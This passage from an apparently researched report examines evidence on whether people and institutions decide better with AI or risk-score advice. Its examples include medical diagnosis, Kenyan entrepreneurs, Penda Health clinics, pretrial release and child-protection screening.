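For people and the tool together to be more accurate than either alone, people must be right more often than not when they override the tool, and the tool must be right more often than not when they give up their own view for its. Final decisions differ from the tool's only where someone overrode it, so they are more accurate than the tool's exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. The same reasoning applies to the person's own decisions. In the benefits office with 30 per cent unusual claims, suppose that the staff and the tool make their mistakes independently. Staff who decide the unusual claims themselves would then override the tool on 150 of every 1,000 claims, correctly on 105 and wrongly on 45. The net gain of 60 correct decisions makes accuracy six percentage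 points higher than if staff always followed the tool.

The result is so close to an accounting identity that it can't predict which institutions will achieve synergy, but institutions can use it to work out what to count. Campagner and colleagues made these counts for seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a tool's advice and then made a final decision. Synergy occurred in three. In one of these, endoscopists classifying bowel lesions were right 77 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with a tool that was right only 73 per cent of the time. In the other four, the tool was more accurate than the clinicians, and most overrides were wrong.

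Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong tool discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest a different explanation, which is that clinicians overrode the tool too often. When radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the tool, they kept their own answer 87 per cent of the time. They were right in 202 of those cases and wrong in 238. In all four studies, clinicians kept their own answer in more than two-thirds of disagreements. The more accurate a tool is compared with the staff, the larger the share of disagreements in which it is right, and the more selective the staff have to be about overriding it. Five of the seven studies used simulated tools, so the figures may not apply to real ones.

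### Choosing an expert without being one

An institution often has to choose a tool before it has any data of its own on the tool's performance. Philosophers have studied the similar problem of a layperson who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers several kinds of evidence the layperson might use, including track records, agreement among experts, and the experts' interests. He also considers how well the experts argue, but warns that a polished performance is a poor sign of knowledge. Polish is an even poorer sign in a large language model, which can produce fluent text whether or not the content is true.

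Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence for judging an expert. Non-experts can sometimes check these records themselves, because many claims that are hard to judge when someone makes them become easy to judge later. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Few people today could assess it, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Similarly, a clerk who can't predict sepsis can often find out from the records who developed it.

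A track record is less useful for judging a tool when the outcome stays hidden, since nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The record may also come from an earlier version of the software or a different mix of cases. Goldman's most persuasive examples are feats that nobody could manage by luck, such as landing a spacecraft on the Moon, but a yes-or-no tool can look accurate just by always giving the more common answer. A tool is easier to examine than a human expert, though, because it can be run on a thousand old cases. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* expresses doubt that novices can reliably reach better justified judgements by assessing experts. That doubt has less force where an institution can run such a test.

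Agreement is easier to observe than accuracy, but Goldman shows that it counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose experts *X* and *Y* both believe a hypothesis *H*. Learning that *Y* agrees with *X* adds support only if

Pr(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > Pr(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

A guru's blind follower fails this test, because he agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong.

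How much a second tool's agreement adds can depend heavily on whether it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose that half of an office's claims are fraudulent and that two tools are each right 80 per cent of the time, on honest and fraudulent claims alike. If one tool flags a claim, the probability of fraud is 80 per cent. If the second tool also flags it, the probability rises to 94 per cent if the tools' errors are independent, but only to 87.5 per cent if the second tool repeats half of the first one's errors. If the second tool is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent.

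Tools from different sellers may share errors because they learned from the same data or run on the same underlying language model. For example, if two sepsis tools learned from records that count a patient as septic only when a doctor suspected sepsis, both could miss the patients whom doctors overlook. Measuring the overlap requires checking how often the second tool is wrong when the first one is, which the sellers' separate accuracy figures don't show. Similarly, the use of Epic's sepsis model by hundreds of hospitals is strong evidence for it only to the extent that those hospitals tested it themselves and would have dropped it if it had failed.

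Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle may fit human followers less well than Goldman allows, since a person who adopts a guru's opinions has at least chosen that guru over others. Running a second copy of a program involves no such choice, so its agreement with the first adds no evidence.

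Interests are often the easiest of these to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies did. The seller of an AI tool also has a financial interest, and usually chooses which test results to publish and at which threshold. Knowing this gives a buyer a reason to discount the seller's figures, but doesn't show by how much. Asking others in the same industry doesn't solve the problem, because, as Goldman points out, a whole field may exaggerate its results to win funding.

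### What sellers do when buyers cannot judge

Economists have asked when a seller with such interests will still behave honestly. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973 for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert seller can exploit such a buyer. A mechanic can do too little and leave the car broken (undertreatment), replace an engine that only needed oil (overtreatment), or add oil but charge for a new engine (overcharging).

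In their model, sellers behave honestly if either of two conditions holds. One is verifiability, meaning the customer can see which repair the mechanic made, though not whether the car needed it. Suppose oil costs the mechanic $50 and an engine costs him $3,000. If he charges $150 and $3,100, he earns $100 either way and has no reason to lie. If he charges $150 and $3,500, he earns $500 on an engine and only $100 on oil, so he will replace every engine. Customers can work this out from the price list, so the mechanic does best by charging the same margin on both.

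The other condition is liability, meaning the mechanic must provide a repair that works. He then charges one flat price and makes the cheapest repair that is good enough. If neither condition holds, he always makes the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they stop buying and the market collapses unless the cheap repair is likely enough to work that it justifies the price.

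These results depend on the strong assumptions that customers all have the same needs, that they can't take the diagnosis to another mechanic, and that a mechanic who gains nothing by cheating is honest. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the predictions in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Liability greatly improved efficiency, but verifiability had at most a minor effect, contrary to the theory. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided insufficient quality. If software markets work the same way, an institution that puts a contract out to tender may pay less without getting a better tool.

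Sellers of predictive tools have similar opportunities to cheat buyers. A hospital with unusual patients may need a model adjusted to them and get the standard one. It may buy a large language model where a points formula would do, or pay for local testing that nobody carried out. The hospital is in a worse position than a car owner, who at least knows whether the car runs. Dulleck and colleagues distinguish car repairs from goods such as organic food, whose buyers learn neither what they got nor how much good it did them. An unchecked sepsis tool is closer to organic food. Liability worked best in the experiment, but it is weaker for such a tool because nobody can hold a seller responsible for a failure that nobody has noticed. Contracts and outside audits may help, but they also depend on someone measuring results.

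Sellers may also treat buyers better when the buyers seem able to check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The gap doesn't prove that surgeons exploit ignorance, since doctors' families may be healthier or less keen on surgery. Still, Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city often does well to tell the driver which route to take. A hospital buying a sepsis tool could similarly ask the seller what share of alerts were false at a hospital with similar patients.

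## Do people who cannot judge the advice decide better with it?

In hundreds of experiments, people who had AI advice made better decisions on average than people who did not. But that average combines results from doctors and students using both good and poor tools, and some groups of inexpert users did worse with advice than without it.

### The pooled experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. Their automated update of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the original. Both use a measure called Hedges' *g* to put different experiments on one scale:

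*g* ≈ (average score with AI − average score without AI) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose staff score 60 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 would mean that the tool raises their average to about 65. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the tool would then score higher than about 70 per cent of people without it.

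In the update, people using AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by an average of 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The 2024 figures were 0.64 and 0.23. An AI tool can help people and still be more accurate without them, as happened with the fake hotel reviews.

The shortfall matters less to an institution that cannot evaluate its tool, because it doesn't know whether the tool or its staff would do better alone and so cannot choose the better of the two. Such an institution usually starts with its staff working alone, and the average result is better than that.

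The size of the gain depends on the tool. In the 2024 analysis, when the AI was better than the people, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. When the people were better, adding the AI still improved their performance by 0.46. The update also finds a large gain where the AI was stronger, but not where the people were. So an institution can expect the most from a tool that outperforms its staff on the task, but it hasn't checked whether its own tool does. Researchers seldom check this either. The 0.53 estimate rests on 1,955 effect sizes from 451 experiments, but only 54 of those experiments, with 171 effect sizes, also measured the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these 54 may differ systematically from the rest.

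They also stress that the results vary widely. About 93 per cent of the variation between effects in the update reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular office. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for estimating missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not consider that conclusive. The pooled figures also combine speed, accuracy and creative quality as if they were interchangeable, and they measure performance on a task, not what later happened to a patient or an organisation.

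AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the initial screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. That is reassuring, but models from different companies may make the same mistakes, just as two sepsis tools trained on similar records may.

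In the update, crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks, gained less from AI than other participants. They may have known less about the tasks, which would suggest that inexpert users benefit less, or they may have cared less about getting them right. Experiments that follow particular groups of users can distinguish between these explanations better than an average can.

### Consultants and small businesses

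People with little skill sometimes gain the most from an AI tool. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer support agents. The assistant passed on their practices to novices, whose productivity rose the most. *Verified, not generated* suggests that weaker users catch up when the AI supplies expertise they lack or works on tasks where its output is reliably good.

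Dell'Acqua and colleagues found both gains and losses among consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4, a 2023 language model. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes the experiment, which involved 758 consultants. On tasks within the model's ability, those who started below average improved by 43 per cent and stronger performers by 17 per cent. But on a task beyond the model's ability, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it, according to *Verified, not generated*.

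Here the consultants seem to have done worse because the tool gave a wrong answer and they accepted it. Colleagues without the tool did better, so the problem was not simply too hard for consultants. The hypothetical benefits office in the previous section loses accuracy in the same way when its staff follow the tool on unusual claims.

The owner of a small business faces a different problem, because most of the advice may be sensible but only some of it right for her business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs that ran from May to November 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each entrepreneur either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or links to business training guides, and they expected the guides to make little difference. The participants sold things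 like clothes, food and farm produce. They were 26 years old on average, and about half had finished college.

The researchers found no clear effect on average revenue and profit. When they divided the entrepreneurs by how well their businesses had done beforehand, the assistant made the weaker half do nearly 10 per cent worse and may have made the stronger half do over 15 per cent better. After a correction for testing several hypotheses at once, the loss was statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level (*p* = 0.02), but the gain was not (*p* = 0.09).

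The weaker entrepreneurs did not seem to ask worse questions. Their questions averaged 13 words and the stronger group's 15, the two groups asked about similar topics, and the assistant's answers were almost equally long. The groups differed in which advice they followed. Stronger performers tended to carry out advice specific to their business, while weaker performers tended to follow generic recommendations, according to a review, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026). For example, the assistant might suggest both cutting prices and renting out new gaming accessories. Any business can cut prices, but for one with thin margins that may be the worst suggestion.

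The data on discounts and advertising fit this account only partly. Among weaker performers, 41 per cent of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business, and the assistant raised that by about 12 percentage points. But 55 per cent of the stronger performers without the assistant also mentioned them, so discounts and advertising can't be bad for business in general. They may suit some businesses and not others, or the weaker group may have carried them out badly. The experiment does not show which, since it relies on owners' short descriptions of what they had changed.

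Otis and colleagues told everyone with access to the assistant that its advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about what to implement, but this did not prevent the loss. A general warning doesn't help a user tell which suggestion is bad. The owners also couldn't easily learn from experience. A shopkeeper who cuts her prices sees her revenue afterwards, but not what it would have been if she hadn't cut them. The researchers could estimate that only because they had 318 other entrepreneurs for comparison.

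### Members of the public with medical questions

Bad choices also made users' results much worse in an experiment on medical advice, although some of the harm came earlier, from what they told the tool. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache. They then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Doctors had written the right answers in advance.

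The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. This makes it possible to follow the answer from the tool to the user:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | Model given the whole scenario | Model talking to a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | under 35% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | under 35% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | under 35% |

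On average, about 26 percentage points disappeared between the first column and the second, and at least another 34 between the second and the third. More than half of the loss therefore arose after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. (The split is approximate, because a participant could also list a condition that the model had never mentioned.)

The first loss came partly from people leaving out information the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants opened with only part of the necessary information, and fewer than half of those added symptoms later. They did not know which details mattered, and doctors ask questions to get those details. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark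 room.

As for the second loss, the models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were right. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39 per cent were right, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. One participant said that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another appears to have used a cleverer method, holding back a piece of information and then using it to test the model's suggestions.

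The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a language model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and only about 43 per cent of all choices were right. The models had less potential to help with this choice than with naming conditions, since they were right in only 56 per cent of cases when given the whole scenario.

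Doctors might do better than the public, but the experiment did not test doctors. Bean and colleagues cite another study in which physicians with a language model only slightly outperformed physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Expertise may therefore reduce these losses without removing them.

A buyer could not have foreseen the problem from the models' exam results. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, models scored above 80 per cent in several cases where users of the same model scored below 20 per cent. Replacing the participants with a second language model that played the patient did not help either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, and their performance on a scenario did not predict how well real people did on it. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when given the whole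 scenario but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The difference in conversation may be due to chance, but it illustrates how a buyer who tests tools without users might choose the wrong one.

The scenarios were invented, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or panic. The models are also two years old. Newer ones answer medical questions better and may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether this progress will help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do and what people get from it.

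### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, avoided part of this problem by having its tool read the patient's record. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review what the officer has typed at each stage of a visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the officer has to read the warning before continuing but can then ignore it. Officers don't have to decide when to ask for advice or how to phrase the question, but the tool can still use only what they have written down.

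*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom Penda had randomly assigned to use the tool. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had used it reviewed a sample of 5,666 records. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

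A second trial, which began within days of the first ending, focused on patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than the other. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

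In the same trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Two things could explain why there was still no clear effect on patients. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover by themselves, so even much better reasoning might change few outcomes. A small benefit would also be hard to detect with failures in only 2 per cent of patients.

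The other possibility is that the tool improved the records more than the care. Reviewers in both studies judged what clinicians had written, and a tool that flags missing details gives clinicians a reason to write more. In the trial, the researchers found no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly, prescribed malaria drugs wrongly, or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. But several of these comparisons involved few patients, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the language model cost. Both explanations may be partly right.

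Clinicians also left much of the tool's advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28 per cent. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that the record did not show, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Even so, the loss at Penda came mostly from clinicians disregarding good advice, whereas the consultants had accepted bad advice.

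A clinician can sometimes check an alert without being able to judge how often the tool is right. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who, using her stethoscope, heard a whoosh in an infant's heart that she says she would have missed without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart problem. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had no equally quick way to find out whether a discount would be profitable.

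### From individuals to institutions

Most of these experiments tested individuals who decided for themselves what advice to accept. An institution can organise that choice, and Penda did so with checks that a single user could not run. Before expanding an earlier version of the tool, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases and found no harmful advice. Penda also ran the current version silently for clinicians in the control group, which showed what alerts they would have received.

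Managers could then track the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. Korom and colleagues report that after the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings than among those who could not. Penda spent time with clinicians and learned that slow computers were delaying the advice. It sped up the software, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share then fell substantially, and the difference in errors between the two groups grew. Penda did not assign the coaching at random, so practice with the tool could explain some of the improvement.

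Almost any institution could count unresolved warnings, because doing so takes no medical or technical knowledge. But the count measures only whether staff follow the tool. Penda's own medical staff had reviewed the warnings and found them generally good before Penda pressed its clinicians to heed them. An institution that applied the same pressure without the review could train its staff to follow a bad tool. Penda also had years of experience with digital records and clinical audits, so it is not representative of clinics that have neither.

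Simpler procedures might help institutions that have less expertise. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised average performance, but people who were less able to work with AI gained little or did worse. Giving participants conceptual maps, a standard aid showing how the ideas in a subject fit together, reduced the spread in results. A smaller spread makes results more predictable, but it can come from holding back the best performers. In the pooled experiments, people and AI also did better together when each handled a different part of the task, although *AutoAnalysis* treats this only as an idea to test in future experiments.

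An institution also sees far more cases than an individual. A shopkeeper may set a new price a few times a year, but a benefits office that decides thousands of similar claims can compare those decided with the tool to those decided without it. However, an agency that builds a mistake into its procedure repeats it in every case, as Australia did when it averaged people's incomes, while entrepreneurs make their mistakes separately and in different ways. Experiments on individuals can therefore understate both how much an institution could gain from a tool and how much harm it could do with one.

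## Do risk scores help courts and child-protection agencies?

In some courts and child-protection agencies, staff see a score estimating the risk of a bad outcome, then make the decision themselves. A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court found no clear benefit from a score. Two trials in child protection found fewer signs of harm to children, though the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

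### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps judges decide whether to release arrested people before trial. It uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and to give a yes-or-no warning about violence. A fixed formula then uses these results to recommend either release on a signature or cash bail.

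*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of the PSA in Dane County. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the number was even. Either way, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record. The trial enrolled cases for about 30 months from mid-2017. The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, around 40 per cent of the cases enrolled.

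The judge released about the same share of people on a signature with the PSA (705 of 948) as without it (705 of 943). But the PSA did change some decisions. The judge's decisions matched its recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and showing it to the judge raised that by 5.6 percentage points.

Because of selective labels, nobody knows how many people the judge gave cash bail needlessly. But Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate whether the PSA changed that number, because chance had made the two groups comparable. The counts that Imai and colleagues give for new offences show the calculation:

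| Per 1,000 arrestees | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, then offended | 224 | 213 | −11 |
| Released on a signature, did not offend | 524 | 531 | +7 |
| Given cash bail needlessly | unknown | unknown | −7 |

With the PSA, the judge released seven more people per 1,000 who did not go on to offend, so the judge must have given cash bail to about seven fewer people who would not have offended if released. The judge also released 11 fewer people per 1,000 who went on to offend, making 17 or 18 fewer mistakes per 1,000 in total.

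A difference this small could easily be due to chance. For violent offences, the same calculation gives about 20 more mistakes per 1,000. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between arrestees, found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new offences or violent offences. They call their estimates relatively precise. The unadjusted counts in the table, however, have a margin of error of about 73 mistakes per 1,000 in either direction. The trial therefore makes a very large improvement unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

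Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had replaced the judge. The PSA never decided alone in the trial, but replacing the judge would have changed only the decisions on which the two disagreed. The outcome is known where the PSA was stricter than the judge but not where it was more lenient, so the researchers calculated results under the best and worst assumptions about the unknown outcomes. Even with that uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail. It recommended cash bail for about 36 per cent of people, while the judge required it for about 25 per cent.

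Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent offences, the judge does better than the PSA if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent offence. For missed court dates, the judge does better if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses a date. Below those values, the data don't show which does better, and they don't show the PSA doing better at any value.

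The researchers then gave the facts used by the PSA to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide on cash bail. Its decisions also included more needless cash bail than the judge's, and more mistakes overall. But the judge had the police officer's account of the arrest, which neither Llama 3 nor the PSA had. A newer model with the whole file might or might not do better.

Evidence from other courts is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had "at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions". They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk assessment was associated with 37 per cent lower odds of incarceration and 15 per cent lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, a court that adopts a score may also be trying to jail fewer people in other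 ways. They also describe a study of sentencing in which the effect of a tool's recommendations shrank over time, so even a real effect may not last.

### A child-protection trial in Colorado

American child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of possible abuse or neglect each year and can't visit every family. A child may be injured or killed if they miss a case, but a needless investigation intrudes on a family and takes time that another child may need.

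Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports to investigate and select about 30 per cent. The score, from 1 to 20, estimates the risk that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. It uses several hundred facts, mainly about the family's past contact with the agency, but not the allegation in the current report.

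For 17 months, a trial randomly selected which families' risk scores the teams could see. It included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again, so the researchers could follow children over time. The teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where one was available.

The researchers measured harm using hospital records, which did not depend on the agency's decisions. Among the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, those in the control group averaged 0.21 later hospital visits for injuries. Children whose teams could see the score had 0.06 fewer visits on average, a reduction of 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: about 6 to 51 per cent). Visits for cancer and COVID-19 did not change, which suggests that families were not simply avoiding hospitals.

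The main outcome was an index combining injuries with four other kinds of hospital visit. It fell by 0.061 standard deviations, just enough to be statistically significant. Much of the fall appears to come from very few children. About 20 fewer children than expected were in the worst 1 per cent on the index, where every child scored at least 2.6 standard deviations worse than average. Moving 20 children from that group to the average would by itself produce nearly half of the overall improvement. The tool may have spared a few children severe harm, but a result that depends on so few children could also more easily arise by chance.

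The researchers had not specified the first-year sample in advance. They chose it because children who joined later had only a few months of hospital records, and because everyone's scores became visible once the trial ended. These reasons are sensible, and including all the children gave similar results, but the unplanned choice is another reason not to treat 29 per cent as a precise figure.

### Better choices without following the score

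The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and so did the rate among children with high scores, so the drop in injuries did not come from teams investigating more of those children.

According to Grimon and Mills, the teams instead chose better among children with similar scores. Investigators, who didn't normally see the score, found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and on 6 per cent when the team hadn't. Teams with the score also chose children whose family history, earlier hospital visits and other characteristics predicted more harm, even though the teams couldn't see the hospital records.

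Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer later hospital visits that indicated harm when the score had been visible. This is weaker evidence because it relies on the same later records as the main result, so both figures would have improved if the children in the group with scores had been luckier. Later luck can't explain why investigators found more injuries or why teams picked children with worse histories, so those findings are better evidence that the teams' choices improved.

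Grimon and Mills think the score improved the teams' choices by redirecting their attention. A family's record can be long and disorganised, and with a score to summarise it, the team could concentrate on what the caller had just reported, who had custody and whether other children were at risk. These details matter because a family's past can mislead. A child with no history may need a visit because of an allegation of sexual abuse, and a child with a long history and a high score may not need one if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect.

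Three findings fit this account. When the score was available, teams mentioned siblings or custody in their notes 4.1 percentage points more often (*p* = 0.059). They also used words about timing or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", 4.3 points more often (*p* = 0.039). The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams' notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

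But the notes are weak evidence. The researchers did not know in advance that they would have them. They found nothing in two open-ended searches for patterns, so they drew up lists of words based on their theory. Neither result would be significant at the 0.05 level after a standard correction for making two comparisons. The screen also listed a score for every child in the report, so a team that copied down the scores might have mentioned siblings more often without thinking harder about them.

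Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any visible number would have helped by reminding teams to consider the family's past. To separate this from the effect of the score itself, a trial would have to give some teams a reminder or a written summary without a score. So there is fairly good evidence that the teams chose better, but much less evidence of how the tool helped them.

### Northampton County

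*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 reports about children. The trial randomized whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. When supervisors saw the score, they placed more of the children at the highest predicted risk in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for children at lower risk. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors had seen the score.

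The fall in new reports is encouraging, but it may not mean that fewer children were injured. Some of the fall could follow automatically from the extra foster placements, because those children no longer live with the parents a teacher or neighbour might have reported. That part of the fall would not show whether the children needed to leave home. Reports can also concern less serious problems. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, stopped having its own tool predict new reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a paper by the county's human services department.

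The Colorado trial's main outcome avoided this problem because hospitals recorded the injuries. New reports in Colorado fell by about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance, and removals from home did not fall. The two trials therefore agree in direction but do not closely confirm each other. Teams in Colorado seem to have chosen better without following the score, whereas supervisors in Northampton did more for the children with the highest risk scores.

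### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Critics worry that a risk score based on an agency's past decisions will repeat its biases. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a score in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from before and after that date. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

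Before staff had the tool, they were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap was still 6 points. After the tool was introduced, the overall gap narrowed by 3.3 points. In the simplest comparison, the gap narrowed because staff investigated fewer reports involving Black children, while the rate for white children hardly changed. The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

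These changes came mainly from reports with the highest scores. Allegheny also had a rule for using the score. When it was above 17 and the family had a child aged 16 or under, staff investigated by default and needed a supervisor's approval not to. This rule may have contributed as much to the narrowing as the information in the score did. Without a rule, people can apply the same score differently to different families.

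The county did not assign the tool at random, so another change around the same time could have narrowed the gap. The researchers checked that the rates for Black and white children had been moving in parallel beforehand. For removals, they also made a comparison with cases involving certain allegations of abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. The gap in removals narrowed relative to the gap in those cases, so a general change in how the agency treated Black families is a less likely explanation.

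An agency could close the racial gap by making more mistakes about white children, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions got better. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that both needless investigations and missed cases became less common for Black and white children alike. But they classified cases by whether the agency later removed the child, which is also what the tool predicts. If investigators wrongly removed some children, those removals would count as successes. An earlier evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that the tool and its associated policies may have slightly reduced accuracy on one measure.

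The randomised trials give some support to the finding on race. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. In Colorado, the score sharply reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, but the whole trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

### Why might the two fields differ?

The randomised trials differ in several ways at once:

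| | Dane County | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Judge | Teams of social workers | Supervisors |
| Did decisions move towards the score? | Slightly | No | Yes, at the highest risk |
| Later outcome | Little change in offences or missed court dates | Fewer hospital visits for injuries | Fewer reports of maltreatment |

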